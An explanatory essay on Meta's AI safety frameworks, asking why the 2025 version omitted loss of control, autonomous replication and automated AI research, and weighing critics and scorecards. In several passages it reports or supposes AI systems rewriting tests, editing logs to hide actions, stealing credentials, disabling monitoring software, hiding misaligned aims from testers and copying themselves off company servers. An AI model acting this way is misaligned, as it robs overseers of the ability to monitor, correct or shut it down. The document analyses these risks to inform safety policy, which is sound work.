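# Loss of control, autonomous replication and AI self-improvement: what Meta's Frontier AI Framework left out

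## What a safety framework is, and which risks are in dispute

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer says which capabilities would make a model too dangerous, and what the company will do if a model reaches them. Meta published its first, the Frontier AI Framework (the 2025 framework), on 3 February 2025. In it Meta (2025) set thresholds only for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. Critics objected that it had none for an AI system that escapes human control, copies itself to other machines or takes over the work of AI researchers. Meta replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (the 2026 framework), dated 7 April 2026, which adds loss of control as a third area of risk. How much of the gap remains is still an open question, because Meta names self-copying in the new framework as a danger worth studying but sets no threshold for it.

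The framework's title may have changed again. In *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), its October announcement of new models, Meta said it follows a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which could be a new version or just a new name.

### The Seoul commitments

Meta wrote the 2025 framework to keep a promise it had made in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The two governments announced this voluntary text on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the summit. Sixteen organisations signed it: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The commitments define "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence.

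The signatories promised to assess the risks of such models before deploying them and, where appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. They would also state in advance what they would do if a model reached a threshold. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Before the next summit, in France, each company was to publish a safety framework showing how it had met these commitments.

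The signed text does not list the severe risks. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), gave one example, "the risk of misuse of technology by bad actors". In a statement in that release, Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, put thresholds for "meaningful, effective and sufficient human control" at the core of frontier safety. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, used his statement to discuss open-source models and wider access to the technology. The signed text allows for all three concerns, and a company could write a framework about weapons and hacking alone and still, on the face of it, have done what it promised.

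Several companies published their policies shortly before the deadline. METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models, had proposed such policies in 2023. In August 2024 it could compare only three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but by March 2025 it counted twelve. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit of February 2025. On 7 February, Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined the list of signatories, bringing it to twenty (MLex, 2025).

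Companies published frameworks more slowly after the Paris summit, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed twelve companies with published frameworks in its December 2025 edition. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among the signatories that had not published one. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Nobody had agreed on a penalty for missing the deadline. In the UK government's release, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, had welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

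### How a framework works

The basic procedure is to name a danger, set a threshold, test the model and act on the result. Companies differ a good deal in what they choose for each step.

To name a danger, a framework describes a believable route from the model to a disaster. Meta calls the route a "threat scenario" and the disaster a "catastrophic outcome". A threshold is the point on that route at which the company has to change its behaviour. OpenAI's policy on biological and chemical weapons, which METR quotes, sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices (people with only a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole production cycle without human intervention once connected to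 laboratory equipment. Meta grades its models as moderate, high or critical and calls these grades risk thresholds.

Testing usually begins with cheap automated questions and becomes more realistic if a model does well on them. One of the more expensive methods is the uplift study, in which some participants attempt a task with the model while a control group has only textbooks, the internet and older AI models. If the first group does much better, the model has helped. Testers also try to draw out everything a model can do, for example by giving it tools or using a version that has not been trained to refuse requests. Otherwise, they might conclude that a model is harmless when it was only badly prompted. METR found that seven of the twelve policies make some commitment to drawing out a model's full abilities.

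In the last step, the company has to act on its promise. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a "High" model, and for a "Critical" one it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release. Across the industry, METR counted nine policies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Bilge (2026), writing for the campaign group ControlAI in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, reported that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. Citing the Financial Times, Bilge also wrote that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold. Campaigners have an obvious interest in that story, but it does point to a real weakness of the arrangement, which is that the company that builds the model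 also sets the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the scores.

The first step matters most in the dispute about Meta. If a company leaves a danger off its list, it sets no threshold for it, and a model could acquire the dangerous ability without triggering any rule in the document. The company may still be assessing that danger. Meta stated in the 2025 framework that the document did not reflect the full spectrum of risks it assesses, but outsiders can hardly hold a company to checks it has not described.

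### The risks in dispute

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. In a scenario much like one Meta described in 2025, a criminal gang might have a model carry out an entire attack on a company, from breaking into its network to holding its data for ransom, for far less than it would cost to hire hackers on the black market. Only the gang intends harm, and the model does what the gang asks.

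Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. For example, a coding system told to write a program that passes a set of tests might rewrite the tests instead. Behaviour like this already occurs. In an opinion piece, *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) wrote that current systems can edit their own logs to conceal what they have done, steal user credentials, and take over the computers they run on to alter the tests meant to assess them. She added that they sometimes do such things without being asked. A more worrying variant is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' objectives while they are watching but secretly pursues conflicting ones.

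Misalignment concerns what a model tends to do, which developers call its propensity. This is separate from its capability, or what it is able to do. If a misaligned model cheats on every test but is too weak to plan more than a few steps ahead or hide the cheating, its developers will notice and retrain it. The same tendency would be more dangerous in a much stronger model, which might be able to hide it. Judging how dangerous a misaligned model is therefore requires testing both its capability and its propensity.

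Meta's 2026 definition of loss of control describes a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off an AI system that could have significant real-world effects, and have no feasible way to regain that power. In the familiar version, a misaligned system outwits the people who monitor it. Meta also describes a company that lets AI supervise its operations for so many years that the staff lose the skills to do it themselves, and nobody can step in when the system malfunctions. This kind of loss of control can happen without the system having any hidden aim.

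People still disagree about how close any of this is. The International AI Safety Report 2026 identified loss of control as a possible risk if future systems learn to evade monitoring, pursue long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. According to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, the report judged that current systems don't have these abilities at the level needed for loss of control, and noted that experts disagree about how likely it is. That judgement dates from early 2026, before the large-scale cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. Piper cites the attack as a recent case of AI misbehaviour, so the report may understate what newer systems can do.

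Autonomous replication is a narrower risk, in which a model copies itself onto rented servers and keeps running after its developer switches off the original. According to METR, the model would need to be able to copy itself across servers, manage its own deployment and generate the revenue to pay for it. Replication is one route to loss of control, because switching off a single machine would no longer stop the model. It doesn't require misalignment, since a criminal could misuse an obedient model by ordering it to spread.

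With AI research automation, the system may do exactly what its developers want. A laboratory might ask a model to propose changes to a training method, run the experiments and keep whatever works, then give the same job to the better model that results. If each generation does more of the work on the next, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement. Outlook India reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was delegating a growing share of its development work to AI agents, but that fully autonomous development of a successor had not yet happened and was not inevitable. Piper says both Anthropic and OpenAI intend to go much further, until the humans mostly read experimental results and review reports.

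An AI research system that follows instructions is dangerous mainly because it could speed up AI development. A safety framework depends on testers examining each model before a more capable one replaces it, which they can't do if new abilities appear faster than anyone can evaluate them. Rapid progress could also make every other danger on the list arrive sooner, including the weapons risks that Meta had covered from the start. On 22 November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people are unlikely to be able to control AI that achieves "unconstrained recursive self-improvement", according to NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'*.

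METR lists automated AI research, biological weapons and cyberattacks as the three threats that appear most often in companies' safety frameworks. Only some frameworks include autonomous replication and deceptive alignment. By the end of 2025, Meta's omission of automated AI research was therefore more unusual than its lack of a threshold for autonomous replication.

### Open weights and closed access

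A trained model consists largely of numbers called weights, or parameters. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight. Anyone can then download it, run it on their own machines and train it further, and the developer cannot take those copies back. A closed developer keeps the weights private and offers its leading models only through its own services, where it can watch for abuse, add safeguards or withdraw access. Meta long favored open release, and Fortune (2025) contrasted its free release of its flagship Llama system with the approach of many rivals. In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described this as a pivot from its open strategy.

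Withholding a model's weights helps protect against misuse, since a criminal who has them can try to train the safeguards away. It offers much less protection against loss of control. Meta wrote in 2026 that such risks may be similarly likely under any type of deployment, including when only its own staff can use the model.

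## What the 2025 framework covered and how its rules excluded the rest

Meta organised the 2025 framework around the disasters it wanted to prevent. It worked out how someone might use a model to cause each one, and set its thresholds by how much the model would help. Some developers instead start with an ability, such as writing malware, and decide how much of it is too much. Meta argued that abilities change as the technology develops, while the outcomes worth preventing stay roughly the same. The same ability can also do good or harm, so Meta wanted to avoid exaggerating a model's risk "based on the presence of a particular capability alone".

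### The six outcomes

Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), the announcement accompanying the framework, presented cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons as the areas with the most critical risks. Meta listed three catastrophic outcomes in each area and described eight threat scenarios that might lead to them.

| Outcome | What Meta wanted to prevent | How it might happen |
|---|---|---|
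| Cyber 1 | Automated takeover of a company network that follows best security practice | A model carries out a whole attack, such as a ransom or the theft of trade secrets, very quickly or for much less than black-market hackers charge |
| Cyber 2 | Automated discovery and use of critical flaws in popular software before defenders can find and fix them | A model finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find |
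| Cyber 3 | Widespread economic damage from long-running scams on a large scale | A model runs a scam from start to finish, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money |
| CB 1 | Spread of known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill | Small groups learn enough science to complete complex procedures, or can reliably carry them out in a laboratory |
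| CB 2 | Spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known ones, to highly skilled people | A well-resourced group produces a high-impact agent in quantity, or upgrades a weaker one to match it |
| CB 3 | Development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities by highly skilled people | A group with extensive resources develops a new agent meaningfully faster |

For each scenario, Meta gave examples of the abilities a model would need, such as solving hacking puzzles at a professional level or having PhD-level knowledge of the relevant branch of biology. It kept the detailed steps private for security reasons. It stressed that its models could not yet do these things. Meta was therefore willing to set thresholds for dangers that did not yet exist, provided they were of a kind its rules allowed.

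Meta defined threat modelling, which produced the list, as working out how "threat actors could leverage frontier AI" to cause a catastrophe. The actors it considered included governments, private groups, experts and amateurs. This definition excludes catastrophes that an AI system causes without anyone asking it to.

### Autonomous attacks and autonomous systems

All three cyber outcomes involve a good deal of autonomy. In Cyber 1 the model completes the entire attack by itself, and for Cyber 3 Meta would look for a model that can plan and finish long tasks without help. But autonomy in these scenarios only saves a criminal the cost of hiring hackers, whereas people who worry about loss of control have in mind systems that do things nobody asked for.

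Escaping a developer's network and carrying out a Cyber 1 attack require some of the same skills. A model trying to escape might need to move between machines, gain higher access rights and send out data. Meta named all of these as possible steps in a Cyber 1 attack, so its Cyber 1 tests would provide some indirect evidence about whether a model could escape. That evidence would be incomplete because the Cyber 1 threshold is breaking into a well-defended company, and a model already working on a company's servers with a valid password might need much less skill. Meta also described no test of propensity, so a model that attacks only when told to could get the same score as one that attacks unprompted.

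The framework only partly covers self-copying. If a gang ordered a model to break into a company's servers and install copies of itself there, the break-in would count towards Cyber 1 under Meta's rules, but the copying would not count at all.

Most of Meta's example safeguards are also meant to stop human attackers. They include filters against misuse, checks of users against sanctions lists, and blocks on access from certain places. A sanctions check doesn't help if the model itself is causing the trouble. Meta's other examples, further training and releasing a model in stages, could help somewhat against a misaligned system, although Meta did not discuss that use.

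The framework mentions deception only once, in a passage where Meta wrote that its test environments should account for abilities, such as deception, that could make the results unreliable. Meta evidently recognised in February 2025 that a model might mislead its testers, but it treated this as a measurement problem. A model caught deceiving its testers would not get a higher rating for that reason.

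### The three thresholds

A model's rating depends mainly on "uplift", Meta's word for the extra help it provides towards carrying out a threat scenario.

| Rating | When Meta gives it | What Meta does | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The model would not provide significant uplift towards any threat scenario | Release, with safeguards that depend on the test results and the type of release | Depends on the release plan |
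| High | The model provides significant uplift but does not make it possible to carry out any scenario | Do not release, and add safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate | A core research team |
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one scenario, and Meta cannot reduce that risk enough in the planned deployment | Stop development and look for safeguards | A small number of experts |

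A model "uniquely enables" a scenario if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Even then, Meta did not assume that a catastrophe would follow, because an attacker might still face another obstacle. For example, a group might have perfect instructions for making a weapon but be unable to obtain the restricted materials. Meta would pause development and look for such obstacles. If it found one, it would add a new scenario to the framework and retest the model, and the model's risk level could then drop to high.

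Meta set no numerical cut-off for significant uplift, because it considered the science of testing too immature to support one. Experts, including outside ones where appropriate, would discuss the evidence, and senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment. This left a lot to judgement, but the experts would still be judging how much the model helped with the eight scenarios.

### A model that automates AI research

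Suppose Meta trains a model that can do most of the work of its AI researchers but gives no significant help with any of the six outcomes.

At the planning stage, Meta would compare the model with similar ones from Meta and other companies. If it expected the new model to go well beyond the most advanced existing systems, it would hold a threat-modelling exercise with experts to look for new kinds of risk. Research automation was most likely to be added to the framework's list of outcomes at this point, since Meta promised to design tests for any new outcome the experts identified. But it did not promise that they would consider any particular danger, and they might add nothing.

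Meta would then run an "absence validation test" on an early version, which checks whether the model lacks the abilities that the scenarios require. The model would probably have a few of these abilities, because AI research involves writing code and planning long tasks. Meta gave strong coding ability as an example of what would prompt cybersecurity testing. In this hypothetical case, the further tests, perhaps including an uplift study, show that the model wouldn't help an attacker much.

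One instruction in the framework does concern automated AI research and development (R&D). Meta wrote that its tests account for abilities, "such as automated AI R&D", that might make it easier to enhance a model. In its March 2025 comparison of safety frameworks, METR interpreted this as a point about drawing out a model's full abilities, and noted that Meta did not treat research automation as a threat in its own right. An attacker could, for instance, have the model design extra training that makes it better at virology, and a test of the original version would then underestimate the danger. Under this instruction, research automation matters only if it brings one of the framework's six outcomes closer.

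The model is therefore rated moderate, the lowest grade, and the measure for that grade is "release". Meta distinguished three types of release: closed deployment inside the company or in its products, limited release to trusted partners, and full release to outside researchers and developers. The moderate rating rules out none of them, so Meta could publish the weights of a system that does most of an AI researcher's job and still comply with its framework.

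Meta would not have to publish them. A leadership team makes the final decision and can ask for more tests or safeguards. Objections might also come through Meta's other governance processes, but no threshold in the framework would require the team to say no. Meta could also use the model internally to build its successor. The successor would need its own assessment, but Meta set no limit on how quickly one model could follow another.

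Meta would rate a much weaker model high risk if its only dangerous ability was to significantly help a gang automate romance scams. It would restrict that model to a core research team until safeguards had reduced the risk. The scam model would therefore face tighter rules than the research model, even if the research model could go on to produce something far more dangerous.

A model good enough to automate AI research would probably be good at hacking too, and might get a high risk rating under the cyber outcomes. Meta would then have to reduce the hacking risk, perhaps by training the model to refuse such requests, and could release it with its research abilities intact. Reducing the risk would be harder with open weights, because users can try to train the refusals away. The cyber rules might therefore unintentionally stop Meta from publishing the weights of a model that can automate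 AI research.

### The four criteria

The example depends on research automation being absent from the list. Meta wrote in February 2025 that it sought to include risks that met all four of these criteria:

- Plausible: Meta can identify a causal path to the outcome and define at least one scenario on that path that testers can simulate.
- Catastrophic: the outcome would have large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects.
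- Net new: nobody can currently bring about the outcome, at the scale or cost described or with the kind of attacker described, using existing tools and resources.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the catastrophic effects come at once, or are inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

Meta kept the list in 2026 but reworded one item. An outcome now counts as net new if nobody could achieve it with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". The 2025 wording had no such exception, so on a natural reading, existing tools included AI models already on the market. An outcome could therefore have not counted as net new because a competitor's model already made it possible.

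Loss of control fits the last two criteria well. Existing tools had not produced it in February 2025, and it is irremediable by definition, because people cannot feasibly regain control. Whether it is catastrophic depends on what the system does next, since a system could in principle escape control and behave well. In 2026 Meta had to state as an assumption that catastrophic harm would eventually follow.

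Among Meta's criteria, loss of control is most likely to fail plausibility, because testers can't simulate a whole society losing its ability to switch off a machine. But they can simulate smaller steps toward that outcome, such as a model disabling the software that monitors it. The criterion requires only one such scenario along the path, so a step like that could have been enough to meet it.

Autonomous replication is much easier to simulate. Testers can give a model access to its own weights and ask it to set up a working copy on another machine. Magic, a company that builds coding models, already had a threshold of this kind when METR compared the policies in March 2025. It covered a model that, if given its weights and told to do so, could keep itself running through cybercrime and use the proceeds to make any number of copies of itself.

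The case for including autonomous replication is weakest on harm. A few copies on rented servers would be a nuisance, and the hosting company could delete them. To call replication catastrophic, Meta would have needed to explain what many copies would do, and some of the obvious answers, such as breaking into companies or defrauding people, were already on its list. Replication could still make those harms much harder to stop, which is relevant to the criterion about remedies.

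Tests also existed for AI research automation. METR pointed to MLE-bench and RE-Bench, two public sets of tasks from late 2024 that measure how well AI agents do machine learning engineering. This risk meets the catastrophic criterion less clearly, since faster research harms nobody by itself and may do a lot of good. The harm would come later, through a more capable model that nobody had time to examine properly. Meta limited the framework to outcomes that could arise as a "direct result" of developing or releasing a model, which is probably the strongest reason in the text for leaving research automation out. A company can also normally slow its research down, so the effects are neither instantaneous nor beyond remedy, at least at first.

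### The reasons Meta gave

Meta's criteria therefore give some grounds for leaving out each of these risks, and the grounds are stronger for research automation than for loss of control. Meta made none of these arguments. The body of the 2025 framework does not discuss loss of control or self-copying, and it mentions research automation only in the instruction about testing.

Meta came closest to explaining what it left out when it wrote that its approach let it concentrate on the most urgent outcomes and avoid spreading its efforts across "theoretical risks from particular capabilities" that its technology might not plausibly present. It did not name those risks, but loss of control and autonomous replication are obvious candidates. Meta also noted that experts disagreed considerably about how AI would develop and how soon.

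The remark is a rather weak explanation for the omissions. Meta's models could not yet produce any of the six listed outcomes either, so "theoretical" can't simply mean that something hasn't happened. Meta also took deception and research automation seriously enough to tell its testers to allow for them. It may have believed that those abilities were plausible but the catastrophes they could lead to were not. That position would be coherent, but it would have needed an argument, and Meta didn't publish one in the framework. Meta did call the document a first iteration and wrote that later versions might add outcomes in "entirely novel risk domains".

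The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, used criteria similar to Meta's but included advanced autonomous behaviour. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published in June, four months after Meta's framework, recommended safety frameworks for risks that add to existing dangers, are severe, have a credible path to extreme harm, and could be sudden or irreversible. It named advanced autonomous behaviour as a third area of emerging consensus, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Its examples were systems acting against human intentions and systems that fully automate AI research.

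The two lists differ most in how much certainty they require. Meta wanted a scenario that testers could simulate. The Frontier Model Forum warned developers against too much speculation but accepted that an unlikely risk can be credible. It included autonomous behaviour while acknowledging that nobody had an established way to assess it. A company that requires a good test before it sets a threshold will tend to leave out the newest dangers, because tests for them take time to develop.

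In 2026 Meta added loss of control under almost the same four criteria, which suggests that the criteria were not the main reason Meta left it out in 2025. Better evidence may explain part of the change, since a scenario that looked far-fetched in February 2025 could have become plausible fourteen months later. But Meta also rewrote its definition of threat modelling. The new definition covers how frontier AI could contribute to a catastrophe and does not mention threat actors. Under the old one, Meta's experts looked for people who might misuse a model, so they could have applied all four criteria correctly without considering a model that acts on its own.

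## The critics' case

On 6 February 2025, three days after Meta published the 2025 framework, the Center for AI Policy (2025) wrote in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* that the framework "exclusively focuses on misuse risk". The Center, a Washington group that campaigned for binding AI safety rules, treated Meta's document as an example of why voluntary promises aren't enough, since nothing in US law then obliged Meta to keep them. But the Center found it refreshing that a company with such a large publicity campaign for open-source AI would admit that some models may be too dangerous to release, and it approved of Meta considering both state and non-state attackers.

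The commentary is short, and its point about misuse takes up only a few sentences. A fuller case also has to draw on other critics and on some inference from Meta's own text.

### Agents that cause harm unprompted

The Center for AI Policy began its criticism with agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Experts were predicting that agents would be a major trend of 2025, so the group found it strange that Meta had not considered how agents could lead to a catastrophe.

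The group gave no example, but suppose a company tells an agent to keep its servers running as cheaply as possible and gives it the passwords it needs. The agent finds that a monitoring program uses a lot of computing time and switches the program off, although nobody asked it to. Meta's experts would have begun by asking who might misuse the agent. Since nobody is misusing it or attacking the company here, the incident would not have affected the agent's rating. Today the damage might be a server fault that goes unnoticed. If a much more capable system did the same thing, its owners could lose their best way of seeing what it did next.

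Meta could fairly reply that the Center's wording is too broad, because Meta did consider agents, at least as tools for criminals. But the criticism is correct about agents that do harm without a criminal using them.

It was also reasonable to expect Meta to cover this in early 2025. When METR compared the first three safety frameworks in August 2024, it gave autonomous replication and automated AI research as examples of the abilities for which companies were setting thresholds. A month later, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) wrote in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* that these frameworks typically focus on catastrophic risks, such as those from chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta covered the first two but not loss of control. Three frameworks are a small precedent, and Meta was free to depart from it, but it must have known that other developers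 took the risk seriously.

The Center also objected to how Meta worded its thresholds. Meta gives the critical rating only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The group asked what would happen if another company's model could enable the same attack, or if a small team of human experts could already manage it. On one reading, neither model would uniquely enable the attack, and both companies could carry on. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, later raised a related concern in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They warned that when companies measure their risk against each other, one company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest.

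Measuring risk in this way makes some sense for misuse, because a gang that already has one model capable of planning an attack gains little from a second. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a system that escapes from Meta's servers adds to the danger even if another company's system has already escaped. Neither group of critics makes this point, but it suggests that to repair the omission, Meta would probably have needed a different test for the critical rating as well as a new entry in its list of outcomes.

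The Center was less accurate when it wrote that a model had to possess "all" of the enabling capabilities to exceed a threshold, so that a model which helped with only one important step would not count. In the passage that Stelling and colleagues quote, Meta applied "all" to its first round of tests. If a model has every listed ability and is good enough at them, Meta tests it further. The high rating depends on significant uplift, which a model might provide by helping with a single difficult step. The complaint still has some merit, because a model that lacks one listed ability might never reach the tests that measure uplift.

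### Models that never leave the company

Under a framework about misuse, the riskiest moment is usually when outsiders get access to a model. But Meta also addressed models that it meant to keep to itself. According to the text that Stelling and colleagues reproduce, it would test how well these models' safeguards held up, possibly using "adversarial prompting, jailbreak attempts, and red teaming". A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model ignore its safeguards, and in red teaming testers play the part of attackers. Meta would also consider that fewer people could use the model and how well it was secured against unauthorised access.

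All of these tests measure whether a person can make the model misbehave. Meta's allowance for limited access also makes sense if the danger comes from the people using the model, because a few dozen vetted employees are unlikely to include someone who wants to build a biological weapon.

Limited access is much less reassuring if the model is misaligned. Unlike ordinary customers, an AI company's researchers may give a model access to training code, large amounts of computing power and the weights of other models. A misaligned model helping to build its successor could introduce a hidden flaw into the successor's training, or alter the tests meant to catch one. It could do this before anyone outside the company had used either model.

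This argument is an inference from what Meta wrote, since neither the Center for AI Policy nor Stelling and colleagues make it about Meta. But the general concern is fairly common. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to misalignment and internal deployment.

Some of Meta's 2025 rules would have helped guard against autonomous replication, though that wasn't their purpose. For a model rated high or critical, Meta promised security protections against hacking and "exfiltration", which means someone copying the weights out of the company. Protections that stop a spy from removing the weights should also make it harder for the model to send out a copy of itself. But for a model rated moderate, Meta wrote only that security would depend on its release plans. An internal model that was good at AI research but poor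 at everything on Meta's list could therefore work under fairly light security.

### Copies that Meta could not take back

Open release makes the omission more serious because it removes a remedy that other companies have, which is to withdraw a model that people are already using. Stelling and colleagues looked for a process for this "de-deployment" in each framework. They found that Meta had not addressed it, "likely reflecting their open-source release approach". This is the closest these critics came to saying that Meta could not recall a misaligned model. They were discussing Meta's rules for halting development in general, so applying the finding to misalignment is an inference.

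Suppose Meta tests a model, rates its risk moderate and publishes the weights. Six months later, outside researchers discover that the model behaves well in what look like tests and pursues other aims elsewhere. A developer that had kept the weights private could withdraw the model the same day or replace it with a retrained version. Meta could publish a corrected version and urge everyone to switch, but copies of the original would stay on other people's machines and in their products, and some of those people would never hear about the problem.

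Misuse poses the same difficulty, since nobody can take an open model back from a criminal either. Meta tried to deal with that by considering the type of release when it assessed a model. But evidence of misalignment may arrive later. With enough effort, testers can usually get a fair idea of whether a model can help someone make a toxin by asking it to try. A sufficiently capable model that secretly has other aims, however, may hide them for as long as it thinks testers are watching. Releasing the weights is permanent, and Meta would have to decide whether to do so when it had the least reason to trust its test results.

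Stelling and colleagues rated Meta best of the twelve companies at watching for new risks after release, with 63%, while none of the others got more than 25%. They gave it 0% for open-ended testing for unknown risks before release, despite its planned expert workshops. This is an odd combination for a company that publishes weights, because by the time Meta finds a new danger, it no longer controls the copies people have downloaded. Meta could still use what it learned to warn users and change its next model.

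In Meta's defense, open weights let outside researchers examine a model closely, so they may discover misalignment that a closed developer's own staff would have missed. Most people who run a copy can switch it off. A model too weak to act on its hidden aims will do little damage however many copies exist, and as stronger systems appear, defenders can use them against it. A closed developer can't always recall its model either, since the model may already have copied itself elsewhere.

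These replies are fairly convincing for the models Meta was publishing in early 2025, but much less so for a model that can plan over long periods and hide what it is doing. At some level of ability, then, Meta would need to stop publishing weights because of what the model might do by itself. That is a reason to set a threshold, even if every model Meta had released so far was safe.

### The scorecards

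Two organisations graded Meta. One, the Future of Life Institute, is a campaigning body best known for its 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Its AI Safety Index grades companies from A to F. In the first edition, published in December 2024, Meta got the lowest grade, an F, and Anthropic got the highest, a C, as reported in Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. Meta rose to a D in July 2025 and got a D again in December.

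The F does not reflect the 2025 framework, which Meta published two months later. The later grades cover it, but only as one element among many. The index is meant to measure a company's overall conduct on safety, including its governance, its research and how openly it reports test results. Outside experts do the grading, and the institute chooses what to ask them. Meta could get a D because of how it treats whistleblowers, and a threshold for loss of control might not have changed the grade. By summer 2026 the institute was crediting Meta with a more detailed framework.

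SaferAI's July 2025 scores are more useful here because SaferAI scored how well a company covered the known risks separately from how well it justified leaving any out. The Future of Life Institute published the scores and their weights for five companies.

| Company | Covering known risks | Justifying exclusions | Risk modelling | Risk identification overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 25% | 0% | 69% | 33% |
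| Anthropic | 50% | 10% | 41% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 36% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 10% | 25% | 17% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 1% | 5% |

Meta got a quarter of the marks for coverage and none for explaining what it had left out, but it still ranked first overall for identifying risks.

The reason is in the weights. Known risks counted for 40% of the overall mark, split equally between covering them and justifying any exclusions. A further 20% was for finding unknown risks, where Meta got nothing, and the last 40% was for risk modelling, which means working out the steps by which a model could lead to harm. Meta's average for known risks was 12.5%, so its overall mark was:

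(0.4 × 12.5) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.4 × 69) = 5 + 0 + 27.6 = 32.6

If Meta had covered as many of the known risks as Anthropic and OpenAI, with 50% for coverage, its average for known risks would have been 25%:

(0.4 × 25) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.4 × 69) = 10 + 0 + 27.6 = 37.6

The omissions therefore lowered Meta's risk identification score by about five percentage points. With no marks for coverage, Meta would still have received about 28%, level with Anthropic. Risk identification made up only a quarter of SaferAI's full assessment, so coverage of the known risks accounted for 5% of the total.

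SaferAI had good reasons for valuing risk modelling. Meta had described how someone might bring about each catastrophic outcome, which made its tests easier to judge, and most of its competitors had published much less. But a company can score well on risk modelling by studying a few dangers carefully and ignoring the others. SaferAI put Meta first of the five mainly for analysing the risks it had chosen, so the ranking does not show that Meta was the best at spotting risks.

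The 25% for coverage is a rough measure too. Google DeepMind got the same mark, although its framework at the time had thresholds for AI that speeds up machine learning research. SaferAI also looked for other risks, such as large-scale manipulation, so Meta's low mark can't be attributed only to leaving out loss of control.

### Twelve frameworks compared

Stelling and colleagues extended this work to twelve companies and 65 criteria, publishing the results in December 2025 and revising them in 2026. They work at SaferAI, so their study gives the same organisation's judgement in more detail and shouldn't count as a second opinion.

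In the revised version, Meta came fourth with 21%, behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%) and G42 (24%), an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped write. The median was 18%. The scores were low partly because the team took its demanding criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their safety practices.

Meta again got 25% for coverage. The team thought nuclear and radiological weapons, persuasion, loss of control and AI research automation were missing. Its summary of Meta's weaknesses includes the line "No mention of loss of control risks or assurance processes". The team uses "assurance processes" to mean measures against loss of control, such as safeguards that would still work if a model turned out to be misaligned. The line accurately describes which risks Meta covered. It omits the two places where Meta touched on related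 abilities, deception and automated AI research, but the team quotes both elsewhere and gives Meta a little credit for each.

Meta scored 10% for explaining what it had left out. The team recognised that Meta's four criteria implied a reason for some of the exclusions, but Meta had never said which criterion each missing risk failed. They found this "particularly notable" because OpenAI used very similar criteria and did track AI research automation. Meta reached the opposite conclusion from nearly the same test, so it ought to be able to say where it disagrees with OpenAI.

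Silence of this kind was common, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for justifying what they left out. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, wrote that it had excluded self-replication and other autonomy risks because studies of their likelihood were methodologically immature and often didn't explain clearly how the harm would happen. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere 10% as well. That seems harsh, since others can check and dispute Cohere's claim, and Meta offered nothing comparable.

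Small differences between the scores don't mean much. Meta's mark for risk modelling fell from 69% in July to 41% in the later study, although Meta had not replaced its framework in the meantime. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also lost marks for risk modelling, so the markers had probably become stricter. Meta also scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which scores a wider range of company behaviour, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to marking only what companies promise in their frameworks. They acknowledge that this could favour a company that makes detailed promises and doesn't keep them.

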